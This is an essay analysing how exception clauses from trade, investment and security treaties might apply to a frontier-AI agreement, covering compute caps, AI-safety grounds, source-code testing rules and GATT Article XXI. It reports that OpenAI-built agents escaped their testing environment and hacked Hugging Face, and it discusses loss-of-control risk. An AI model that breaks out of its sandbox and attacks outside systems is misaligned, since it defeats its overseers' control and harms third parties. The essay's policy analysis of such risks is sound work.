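# Public-purpose and non-discrimination exceptions in an international agreement on frontier AI

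## What treaty exceptions do, and what a frontier-AI agreement might require

An exception clause in a treaty lets a state do what the treaty otherwise forbids, provided it meets stated conditions. A public-purpose exception applies when the state is pursuing an aim of general benefit, such as health or safety. It usually comes with a ban on discrimination, so that a state cannot cite health to block goods from a rival country while still buying the same goods from a friendly one. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has contained such a clause since 1947, and investment, arms-control, environmental and health treaties have their own versions. States have not yet concluded a binding treaty devoted to frontier AI, so anyone drafting an exception for one has to borrow from these fields and judge whether the wording fits.

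Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. The coalition that introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper used it more narrowly. Some of its members explained in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they meant highly capable models that could also be dangerous enough to threaten public safety and global security, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Governments can rank models by capability, at least roughly, but they would dispute model by model which ones are dangerous. Under the narrower definition, a government that won such a dispute would need no exception, because the treaty would not cover its model.

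A common way around that dispute is to regulate an input, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per weight in use for each text fragment in the training data. With a trillion weights in use and 15 trillion fragments, that comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

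A treaty might, for illustration, cap any single training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach the cap, so a developer would need about 8,000 chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Work on that scale is hard to hide, which is much of the reason to use compute as a threshold, although it is only a proxy for what a model can do.

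### A duty and five ways to soften it

The cap could be written as an obligation: "No party shall permit, within its jurisdiction, a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP." Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that consents to the treaty must perform this duty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that breaches the cap must stop and repair the harm, and a serious enough breach may entitle the other parties to suspend their own performance.

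An AI company is not a party to the agreement. The cap affects it only because its government has to pass a law or refuse a licence. Exceptions are also available only to governments, so a company that wants to use one has to persuade its government to invoke it.

Drafters have five main devices for loosening such a duty. The wording below is invented, though each line follows a familiar pattern.

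| Device | Possible wording for the compute cap | Effect on a run above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | "This agreement does not apply to activities for national defence." | A military run falls outside the treaty, whatever its size |
| Permitted use | "A party may exceed the cap to test safeguards, at a facility under international supervision." | The run is lawful while it keeps to the purpose and the conditions |
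| General exception | "Nothing in this agreement prevents measures necessary to protect human life, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily." | The run is lawful if the state can show that it meets the conditions |
| Security exception | "Nothing in this agreement prevents action that a party considers necessary for its essential security interests." | The run may be lawful largely on the state's own assessment |
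| Withdrawal | "A party may leave on six months' notice." | The run is lawful once the notice period ends |

An exclusion is the bluntest type of treaty exception. Once an activity is excluded, the state doesn't have to justify it and inspectors have no right to inspect it. This is tolerable when excluded activities are easy to distinguish from covered ones. It suits AI training poorly, because a defence ministry and a commercial laboratory may use the same chips in the same building, and a contract with the ministry might be enough to relabel a commercial training run as defence work. States are still tempted to use exclusions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty about AI in general, leaves national defence out of its scope.

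Permitted uses and general exceptions both keep the activity inside the treaty, but they differ in timing. The treaty sets the terms of a permitted use beforehand, so the treaty body can check the facility during the run. A state invokes a general exception as a defence, after it has acted and another state has complained. As in trade tribunals, the state invoking the exception has to prove that its reason was good. Reviewing the measure afterwards does little harm when it is an import ban, since the government can lift the ban if it loses. A training run is harder to undo because it produces weights. A tribunal could order the state to delete them, but nobody could be certain that every copy was gone.

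Security exceptions raise the question of who decides whether they apply. In the wording above, the phrase "that a party considers necessary" leaves at least part of that decision to the state that wants to exceed the cap.

Unlike the other four devices, withdrawal ends the treaty relationship altogether, including any inspections the departing state had accepted. If a treaty has no workable exception, a state is more likely to withdraw just when the other parties most want to see what it is doing. Restricting one device therefore tends to make states rely more on the others.

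### Four kinds of duty

Limits on development, such as compute caps, are the first of four kinds of duty that appear in proposals or follow from them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for the strictest limit, an international ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans, on the ground that no technical method in sight would keep such systems under human control. A published draft agreement to prevent superintelligence turns the same aim into treaty articles.

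Duties of inspection and disclosure have wider support. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published with other leaders on 21 September, asks for mandatory testing before deployment, access for independent evaluators and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, goes further for the most capable systems and proposes verification modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and based on compute monitoring. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

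The third kind of duty concerns access to models or chips, on which the states that build frontier AI and the states that buy it want different things. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) warns that a country which adopts foreign systems exposes itself to service restrictions and to "the selective withholding of frontier capabilities". This happened in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the company had to disable both Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos, as Persuasion recounts. Anthropic said it did not think the restrictions were warranted, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. French President Emmanuel Macron called the move "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. An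 access duty would forbid such a cut-off unless an exception covered it. The September call asks governments to ensure access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but not to the models themselves.

Protection of trade and investment, the last of the four, mostly exists already. Trade agreements restrict discrimination against foreign products, and investment treaties protect foreign owners against uncompensated takings. An AI agreement would have to be compatible with these duties or change them, because several proposals would make market access conditional on safety requirements. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), want middle powers to require testing before deployment and independent audits for entry to their combined markets. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*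 reports Macron's view that market access should be conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety.

A phrase such as "measures necessary for safety" affects each of these duties differently. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A similar attack could strike a party to the treaty, and its government might then invoke the safety exception.

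Under the compute cap, the government would be asking to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps to find weaknesses in its own networks before the next attack. The exception would loosen the cap, so more of the training that the treaty restricts as dangerous would take place.

A state that invoked an exception to a duty to report incidents would be asking to withhold information. It might have a good reason, since a full account of how the agents broke out could help others repeat the attack. But the same secrecy could hide a breach of the cap, so a wide exception to disclosure weakens the other duties too.

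Under an access duty, the exception would let the government cut off foreign users from a model or foreign buyers from chips. Someone worried mainly about the spread of dangerous capabilities might welcome that, but a country that joined the treaty to secure access would have gained very little.

The exception serves the purpose trade lawyers designed it for only under the trade duty. If the government bans the import or sale of the model behind the attack and the exporting state objects, the exception protects the ban as long as the government treats comparable models alike.

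Copying one general exceptions clause from a trade agreement into an AI treaty would be a mistake. The clause would permit more training, less disclosure, less sharing and more regulation, and hardly any government or critic would want all four. Writing a separate exception for each duty would make the treaty longer and harder to negotiate, but each exception could be as narrow or as broad as its duty requires.

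### Too narrow or too wide

If the parties write the exception to the compute cap very tightly, some states will stay out, including those whose membership matters most. According to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), Washington fears that binding constraints could weaken American firms while China advances under different rules, and Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. States that do join may find in an emergency that the treaty forbids the response they think they need. They will then breach the treaty or leave it, and neither outcome is better than a supervised exception.

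Suppose the exception lets each party exceed the cap when it considers its security at stake. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already made an argument that would justify using it. On 20 November 2026, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a lead in AI is itself a security interest, every large training run serves that interest, so either country could use the exception to exceed the cap whenever it wanted.

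A wide exception can do harm even if no state abuses it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both countries. Whether a state acts on that depends partly on what it expects the other to do. To illustrate with invented numbers (not theirs), suppose a state values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If it believes the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. An exception that the rival could invoke at will lowers *p*, even if the rival does not intend to invoke it.

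A carefully drawn exception changes nothing for a state that would rather win the race than share in restraint. Replacing the 2 with a 4 to represent that preference makes racing worth 3*p* + 1, which is more than the 3*p* from restraint whatever the state believes about its rival. The treaty would then need inspections and penalties strong enough to make racing less attractive.

The width of an exception depends on several separate choices. A clause can accept many purposes but demand strict proof for each, or accept only one and let the state judge for itself whether that purpose applies. It can also set easier terms for a sixty-day emergency measure than for a permanent one. Making these choices separately gives drafters more options than simply choosing between a wide and a narrow exception.

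### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No current negotiation has begun drafting such a clause. In their call of 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Twenty countries and the European Union were the first to endorse it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the initial signatories.

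France launched its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the launch, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk. By a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, so the UN process has not reached negotiation either.

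On a separate track, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

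That same month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad.

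Voluntary declarations and oral understandings need no exception clause, because a government that changes its mind breaks no law. Exceptions become pressing only when governments start to write binding obligations, and governments do not yet agree on what purpose those obligations would serve. Goldberg notes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that their perceptions of AI risk differ sharply, above all between developed and developing countries. Many countries that buy frontier models but do not build them may see fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as more immediate dangers than a system that escapes human control, and they would expect a treaty's list of public purposes to cover those harms.

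## Whether the usual public purposes cover AI safety

Negotiators drafting a list of public-purpose exceptions would probably start from Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods. *Article XX General Exceptions*, the World Trade Organization's guide to how dispute panels have applied the article, reproduces its ten grounds. Three of them bear on AI. They allow measures "necessary to protect public morals", "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", or "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with the GATT, such as laws against deceptive practices. The other seven concern gold and silver, prison labour, national treasures, exhaustible natural resources, commodity agreements, domestic materials under price controls, and goods in short supply.

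The list is dated, but states keep copying it. ASEAN's *General and Security Exceptions* (2025), a chapter for the goods agreement among Southeast Asian states, still includes the ground for gold and silver. Even the odder grounds can be useful. A government might cite short supply to keep scarce AI chips at home, but that ground comes with the principle that all parties are entitled to "an equitable share of the international supply". Countries that lost access to chips could invoke that principle against the exporting country.

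The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, has a shorter list of exceptions in Article XIV. It repeats the ground for life or health and widens the one for morals to measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". A footnote restricts public order to cases of "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The article mentions safety only under the ground for securing compliance with laws, where safety laws are an example alongside those on fraud and privacy. The remaining grounds deal with tax.

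A government cannot invoke safety directly under the GATS. Suppose a country requires developers to test chatbots for dangerous capabilities, and blocks a foreign service whose owner refused. The government would have to show that the testing law is consistent with the GATS and that the block was necessary to secure compliance with it. If the law applied only to foreign services, the defence would probably fail because the law would be discriminatory. A government that had no such law when a dangerous model appeared could not use this defence, and would have to rely on the exceptions for life or health, or for public order.

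Public order and safety appear as exceptions only in the services agreement, which is a problem because AI systems can be goods or services. A chatbot used over the internet looks like a service. A robot with a model installed is a good, so a government that bans it cannot invoke public order as such. Downloadable weights could be classified as either. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by applying one list of exceptions to models in every form.

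Recent digital trade agreements add a looser phrase, "legitimate public policy objective". Under the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, published in the EU's Official Journal in January 2026, a party may restrict data flows to achieve such an objective if it does not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade barrier or restrict transfers more than necessary. The examples in a footnote include the traditional grounds of public morals, public order and life or health, but also cybersecurity, disinformation and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The digital chapter of the India–EU trade agreement has nearly the same footnote, attached to its rule on source code. India's Department of Commerce, which published the chapter as *Digital Trade* (2026), warned that the text would become final only on signing.

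Trade negotiators have already written AI safety into treaties as a public purpose, but they did so in footnotes to particular articles and did not define "safe" or "trustworthy". The great majority of trade obligations still rely on the older terms for public purposes.

### How far the older words stretch

Tribunals have interpreted public morals more broadly than the other public purposes. In *US – Gambling*, a dispute about American restrictions on online betting, a WTO panel defined the term as "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation maintains, and added that these vary with time and place. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a book chapter on whether the GATS leaves room for regulating data-driven technology, lists the concerns tribunals have since accepted as public morals: the censorship of publications in China, animal welfare in the EU, the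 digital divide in Brazil and money laundering in Colombia. In the animal welfare case, *EC – Seals*, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a tribunal need not identify a specific risk to public morals or determine their exact content.

The life or health ground extends to AI safety more easily. In 1990 a GATT panel reviewing Thailand's ban on foreign cigarettes heard an expert from the World Health Organization and accepted that smoking was a serious risk to human health. Measures to reduce smoking therefore came within the ground, although Thailand still had to show that the ban was necessary. Public order has the highest threshold because of its footnote. Even there, states are likely to have considerable discretion in deciding which of their society's interests are fundamental, according to *International Trade Law and Data Ethics*.

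The table below lists six concerns about frontier AI and whether these grounds cover them. Its conclusions are inferences from the treaty wording and the rulings above, since no trade tribunal appears to have ruled on a measure against a frontier model.

| Concern | Public morals | Public order | Life or health | Safety, through a domestic law | Legitimate public policy objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
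| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Arguably: every society condemns it, but morals is a roundabout way to plead mass killing | Arguably: a mass attack qualifies, if the model's help is real | Plainly: the harm is death and injury | Plainly: a law against such help is a safety law | Plainly: the EU texts name life and public security |
| Cyberattack | Arguably: tribunals have accepted crime prevention as a moral aim | Arguably: an attack on a power grid qualifies, ordinary fraud hardly does | Arguably: a hospital shutdown fits, stolen data does not | Arguably: "safety" may or may not include network security | Plainly: the EU texts name cybersecurity |
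| Loss of control | Arguably: a society may think it wrong to build what nobody can stop | Arguably: human control is a fundamental interest, but experts dispute the threat | Arguably: it covers deaths that follow, not the loss of control itself | Arguably: a law requiring a working shutdown fits | Plainly: the EU texts name safe AI |
| Pace of a race | Not at all: speed as such breaks no standard of right and wrong | Not at all: a race makes threats likelier but is not itself one | Arguably: lives are at stake, but no single model endangers them | Arguably: a mandatory waiting period fits, a limit on rivals' progress does not | Arguably: the list is open, but its examples concern what AI does, not how fast it advances |
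| Concentration of power | Arguably: a panel accepted social inclusion as a moral aim | Arguably: self-government is a fundamental interest, a rival's market share is not | Not at all: nobody need suffer physical harm | Not at all: competition law is not safety law | Arguably: "fundamental interests of society" is wide enough |
| Harm mainly abroad | Arguably: citizens may object to assisting abuse elsewhere | Not at all: "society" most naturally means the state's own | Arguably: the words set no territorial limit | Arguably: only if the state's own law protects people abroad | Arguably: the phrase sets no territorial limit either |

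Loss of control arguably falls under each of the older grounds, but the reason for doubt differs. The "life or health" ground would be of little use if a country lost control of the AI systems that run its banks or ministries but nobody died. Public order suits that situation better, since a society's ability to govern itself is surely one of its fundamental interests. But experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and a panel could take this as a sign that the threat is not yet "genuine".

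Among the risks of frontier AI, a race between developers fits the usual public purposes worst. Suppose a government tries to slow the race by barring from its market any model released less than six months after its predecessor. A model it bars may be harmless. The government is worried about the pressure on every developer to cut back on testing, which would exist even without that model. A panel could accept that the government aimed to save lives and still struggle to connect the ban to that aim.

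Which ground best justifies measures against harm abroad depends on how the harm comes about. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), another chapter in the same book, argues that public morals may justify sanctions against AI that undermines rights in other countries, including export bans that keep a state's own citizens from being "abetters". One of its examples is the European Parliament's call in 2020 to deny China, and Hong Kong in particular, technologies used to violate basic rights. The same reasoning would cover a ban on selling frontier models to an abusive government, but it is less convincing for accidents. If a model from one country helps to start an epidemic in another, the developer may have done nothing that people in its own country consider immoral, so "life or health" is the better ground.

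The usual exceptions cover some of the more immediate worries of countries that buy frontier models better than others. The GATS mentions laws against fraud, and the EU's footnotes mention disinformation. None of these lists mentions employment, and a measure to save jobs from foreign AI would look much like the protectionism that trade agreements exist to prevent. Competition law is somewhat better covered, because a state can plead it under the ground for compliance with domestic laws, where the laws named are only examples.

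### The case for the existing terms

Someone who thinks the existing words are sufficient could argue as follows:

1. General terms such as "life or health" and "public morals" take their meaning from the conditions in which a tribunal applies them, not from those of 1947 or 1994.
2. The gravest AI harms kill people, and "life or health" covers death whatever its cause.
3. Public morals and public order cover most of what is left, because each state largely decides what its own society values.
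4. If an AI safety measure fails before a tribunal, it will therefore fail because it was unnecessary or discriminatory, and a new ground would not save it.

The claim about changing meanings is well supported by the rulings on public morals and by *US – Shrimp*, in which the Appellate Body treated living sea turtles as "exhaustible natural resources". But there is also an older, stricter tradition. According to the WTO guide, a 1991 panel on American tuna restrictions said that panels' practice was to interpret Article XX narrowly, though the GATT parties never adopted its report. The later rulings carry more weight, but most of them concern morals, a term whose content was always going to differ between societies, so they don't guarantee that "life or health" will be read as broadly.

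The phrase "life or health" clearly covers mass death from a biological weapon. It has to be read more generously to cover deaths that would come at the end of a chain of events nobody has yet observed. Thailand could point to people who were already dying from smoking, while a government acting against loss of control over AI could offer only tests and forecasts. How much a tribunal should demand of that evidence is a question for the necessity test.

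The argument is weakest where it relies on public morals. That exception is so broad that it gives AI safety no better standing than censorship, which the Appellate Body has accepted under it. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* notes that governments may want to inspect content-moderation algorithms for compliance with domestic censorship laws. A frontier AI treaty that relied on public morals to cover loss of control would also let a member state ban a chatbot for criticising its ruling party.

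The remaining claim, that measures will fail for other reasons, is probably right about most cases that reach a tribunal. But most regulatory decisions never reach one, and an official who is unsure whether a measure fits any ground may not propose it.

### The case for a named ground

The opposing argument holds that the trouble lies in what the old words take for granted:

1. They presuppose a product whose properties an inspector can establish, and a frontier model is not such a product.
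2. They presuppose a hazard that someone can describe in advance and trace to the product.
3. They presuppose a territory, with the danger arriving at its border.
4. Where these assumptions fail, neither regulators nor companies can tell whether the exception applies, so a treaty should name AI safety as a ground of its own.

The objection that trade exceptions assume a particular product has some merit. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by the WTO secretariat, describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose workings are opaque and whose capabilities and autonomy can shift rapidly. A developer might replace a model twice before a panel ruled on the original version. But Article XX of the GATT refers to "measures" and doesn't require each one to target a particular product. The GATS applies the same test to services, which may not involve a product. The assumption comes more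 from the cases states have happened to bring, such as those about cigarettes and tuna, than from the text.

The point about territory is also overstated, at least for "life or health", which contains no territorial limit. If a foreign developer trains a dangerous system and never exports it, the threatened country has nothing to ban. A better exception would not solve that problem. The country needs the developer's government to have a duty, such as the compute cap.

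The difficulty of proving a hazard justifies naming AI dangers as a separate ground for an exception. By 1990, researchers had spent decades measuring the effects of smoking, but nobody will be able to measure the effects of losing control of AI before it happens. A race between developers can also be dangerous even if no single model is hazardous. If a clause named these dangers, a government would not have to present them as something else, though it would still have to prove that its measure was necessary.

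On the evidence so far, the existing terms adequately cover weapons and the worst cyberattacks. Naming AI safety as a separate ground would extend coverage to loss of control, and to racing if the drafters mentioned it expressly. The new ground should appear only among the exceptions to trade duties, because the same wording as an exception to the compute cap would permit more training.

### What naming it would cost

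Naming "AI safety" in new agreements would give complainants a new argument under older treaties. Under the GATS, for example, a complainant could argue that states mention AI safety when they want to cover it, so the 1994 exception for "life or health" must leave it out. The defending government would reply that the new wording only makes explicit what the old wording already covered. It might well win, but the new wording would have caused an avoidable dispute.

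The European Union's agreement with Singapore contains a partial remedy. Another footnote to the article on data flows states, "for greater certainty", that the provision does not affect the interpretation of the agreement's other exceptions. This was a sensible precaution. The agreement's general article on the right to regulate lists public health, safety, privacy and cultural diversity among its examples but does not mention AI, and a hostile reader could have argued that the omission was deliberate. But the footnote protects only the exceptions in that agreement. An AI treaty would need a broader version that also covered its parties' earlier treaties.

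The other drawback is the potential for abuse. In 1946, during the negotiations that produced Article XX, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that states often misused health rules for "indirect protection" of their own producers. "Safe and trustworthy" AI would be easier to misuse than health, since neither adjective has an agreed technical meaning. A government could devise a test of trustworthiness that only its own companies' models passed. It could also demand technical details for a safety review and hand them to domestic competitors, a risk that *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* raises. The EU's footnotes require an objective interpretation of the public policy objective, which should help a tribunal examine whether a measure really serves that objective, but they don't give it a standard for deciding whether a model is safe.

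Naming particular hazards would leave less room for abuse than naming AI safety as a whole. A clause might list weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on essential services and the loss of human control over AI systems. That list would leave out racing and the concentration of power. States that wanted to include them would have to say so in the negotiations and explain what measures they had in mind, which seems better than discovering the disagreement in a dispute.

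### Source code and testing before release

Many digital trade agreements already restrict a government's power to demand the source code of foreign software, out of fear that some governments were using such demands to acquire foreign technology. Brookings, an American think tank, counts these clauses among the commitments that increase access to AI, and considers that their exceptions leave governments room to pursue other legitimate goals. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), however, finds the exceptions too narrow for auditing AI. It also sees little benefit for companies, because the governments that forced disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clauses.

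Suppose a regulator wants to test, before release, whether every frontier model would help with biological weapons. With black-box access, it can question the model through the developer's interface. A more thorough test requires white-box access to the model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers computed while producing an answer) and gradients (which indicate how a small change in each weight would alter the result). With the weights, testers could also briefly retrain the model to see whether its refusals wear off. Jones and colleagues add a third kind of access, to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

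Whether weights count as source code is unclear. The treaties generally leave the term undefined, and computer scientists have no settled definition that a tribunal could adopt as the ordinary meaning. Weights are produced by training rather than written by programmers, so a narrow reading would leave them outside the ban. The regulator could then demand them without an exception, although rules on trade secrets might still apply. The regulator would probably also want to see the software that runs the model, and much of that is source code on any reading. A wide reading could cover machine-learning models themselves, and even the interfaces that black-box testers use, so a regulator planning routine tests would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

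The exceptions for regulators have broadened over time. The table compares the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Japan–US agreement and two newer texts.

| Agreement | What the specific exception allows | Routine testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Requiring changes to source code so that it complies with the law | No: the exception gives no access |
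| USMCA and Japan–US | Access for selected public bodies, case by case | Doubtful: critics see no room for checks in advance |
| UK–Ukraine | Requiring owners to preserve code and make it available for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Probably, if a regulator or a "designated conformity assessment body" does the testing |
| India–EU, as published | Requiring access as a condition of import, sale or use, for inspection or examination among other purposes | Yes, it seems, if a law requires the test and the tester has public authority |

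The effect of the India–EU text is open to dispute. Kushe's *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (2026) calls its carve-outs "reactive by design". In her reading, Indian authorities could examine source code only once a case was under way, and would have no standing power to test high-risk systems before release. She prefers India's agreement with the UK, which has a footnote that expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability". The UK government's summary of that agreement says more bluntly that nobody can make software owners transfer or disclose source code.

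The wording of the India–EU article allows more than Kushe suggests. It preserves the right of regulators and conformity assessment bodies to demand source code "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use", so they can demand it before the software reaches any customer. The permitted purposes include "inspection or examination", neither of which implies that someone has already broken a rule. The demand must help to secure compliance with a law that pursues a legitimate public policy objective, and the article gives safe and trustworthy AI as an example. The authority must also guard against unauthorised disclosure. A law requiring every frontier model to pass an examination before sale would seem to meet these conditions.

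Without such a law, the exception does not help a regulator. Kushe is also right that the chapter does not require companies to keep logs of how their systems behaved, or to keep one version of a constantly retrained model unchanged for the audit. But the ban covers only source code, so either side could require both in its own legislation.

Who does the testing may matter more than when it happens. Under the India–EU text, a private tester qualifies only if it exercises powers delegated by a government. The UK–Ukraine agreement doesn't define a "designated conformity assessment body", which Jones and colleagues consider a problem for a country like Britain that hopes to rely on private auditors. A government could avoid this problem by having its regulator request the code and hire the auditor, provided the auditor kept the code confidential.

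These clauses will often not apply to frontier models, because they protect only software whose owner comes from another party, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. India's promises to the EU would not stop it from testing their models unless a European subsidiary owned the software, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP. The agreements that do protect American developers are those with Mexico, Canada and Japan, and their exceptions are among the narrowest. The United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses in October 2023, citing the need for room to regulate AI and other digital technologies, but this did not change the agreements already in force.

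If the specific exception fails, a government can fall back on the general ones, which trade agreements usually model on GATS Article XIV. Legal scholars differ on how much these allow. Mitchell, Let and Tang, quoted by Jones and colleagues, advise regulators to demand source code only in exceptional situations, where an AI system poses a high risk to morals, order, life or health. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* expects panels to be more lenient and to accept mandatory disclosure in many cases, because industry self-regulation is not yet an adequate alternative. This difference matters less for frontier models, because only a few would be tested, and they would be tested because they may pose the kind of exceptional risk that even the stricter view accepts. Source-code demands would be harder to justify for credit-scoring or hiring software.

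Treaty wording can also narrow a law before anyone brings a dispute. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, trade officials asked for narrower provisions on source code to match the EU–UK trade agreement, according to Euractiv reporting quoted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a newsletter on trade policy. In an internal note of 9 April 2021, the trade department thanked its digital colleagues for one set of changes and asked for more. The officials still thought the draft went too far, even though the EU–UK agreement already had an exception for regulators enforcing public safety laws. A single episode doesn't show how common such caution is, but it is the best evidence here for the view that vague exceptions discourage regulators.

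Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the source-code clauses and protect companies through trade-secret rules. Failing that, they want a narrow definition of source code that excludes interfaces, and an exception that depends on the function of a test rather than the type of body that performs it. They also suggest a broad carve-out like the one the EU obtained for personal data. In the EU's agreement with Singapore, that carve-out lets a party adopt data-protection measures "that it deems appropriate", as long as its law provides some means of transferring data. Safe and trustworthy AI appears only in a footnote, and a government relying on that footnote has to meet the stricter conditions on discrimination and necessity.

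A frontier AI treaty that required testing before release would have to address these earlier source-code clauses. Under the Vienna Convention, a later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between states that have joined both. A developer's home state could argue that a safety treaty and a trade chapter cover different subjects. A sentence giving the testing duty priority over the earlier clauses would settle this among the treaty's members, but a trading partner that did not join would keep its rights under those clauses.

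## Security exceptions and who decides when they apply

A government whose measure fits none of the usual public purposes can still plead national security. In trade law it would rely on Article XXI of the GATT, which *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints with the main rulings on it. Article XXI gives states more latitude than Article XX, which lists the public purposes. It contains no ban on arbitrary discrimination, so a state can single out one rival. It also protects action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, whereas a measure to protect health under Article XX must actually be necessary.

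Governments have argued for decades about how much discretion the word "considers" gives a state to decide when a security exception applies. If the discretion is total, any state can release itself from the duty by invoking the exception.

### What Article XXI covers

Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, even in peacetime and on non-military subjects. This does little damage in a trade agreement, where few duties require a state to reveal secrets. An AI treaty that copied this exception would lose much of its inspection and reporting, because almost any fact about a frontier model, from its capabilities to the location of its chips, could help a rival.

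Paragraph (b) protects action that the state considers necessary, but only under three headings. One is fissionable materials and the materials from which they come, such as uranium ore. Models and chips are not fissionable materials, but the heading covers action "relating to" such materials. The WTO's Appellate Body has read that phrase in Article XX as requiring a close and genuine link between means and end. A ban on exporting a model that gave real help with enriching uranium might qualify, even in peacetime, but a ban on frontier models in general would not, because very little of what they do concerns uranium.

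The heading for military supplies matters most for AI because it doesn't require a war or a crisis. It covers trade in arms, ammunition and implements of war, as well as trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". This clearly includes chips bound for an army's data centre and, if weights count as goods, a model sold to a foreign defence ministry. If weights don't count as goods, the services agreement has a similar heading for services that provision a military establishment.

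Chips sold to a civilian company are harder to classify. During the negotiations in 1947, an Australian delegate asked whether a country could withhold iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and later to a foreign army. The American delegate answered that it could, provided it was convinced that the sale was meant to supply an army, whether "immediately or ultimately". That reading would cover a front company buying chips for an army. It would not obviously cover weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, because there is no transaction and no particular recipient.

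This heading would also have odd results in an AI treaty, because it concerns trade and a training run is not trade. A defence ministry could use it to justify breaking a rule on chip imports, but not to justify exceeding the compute cap.

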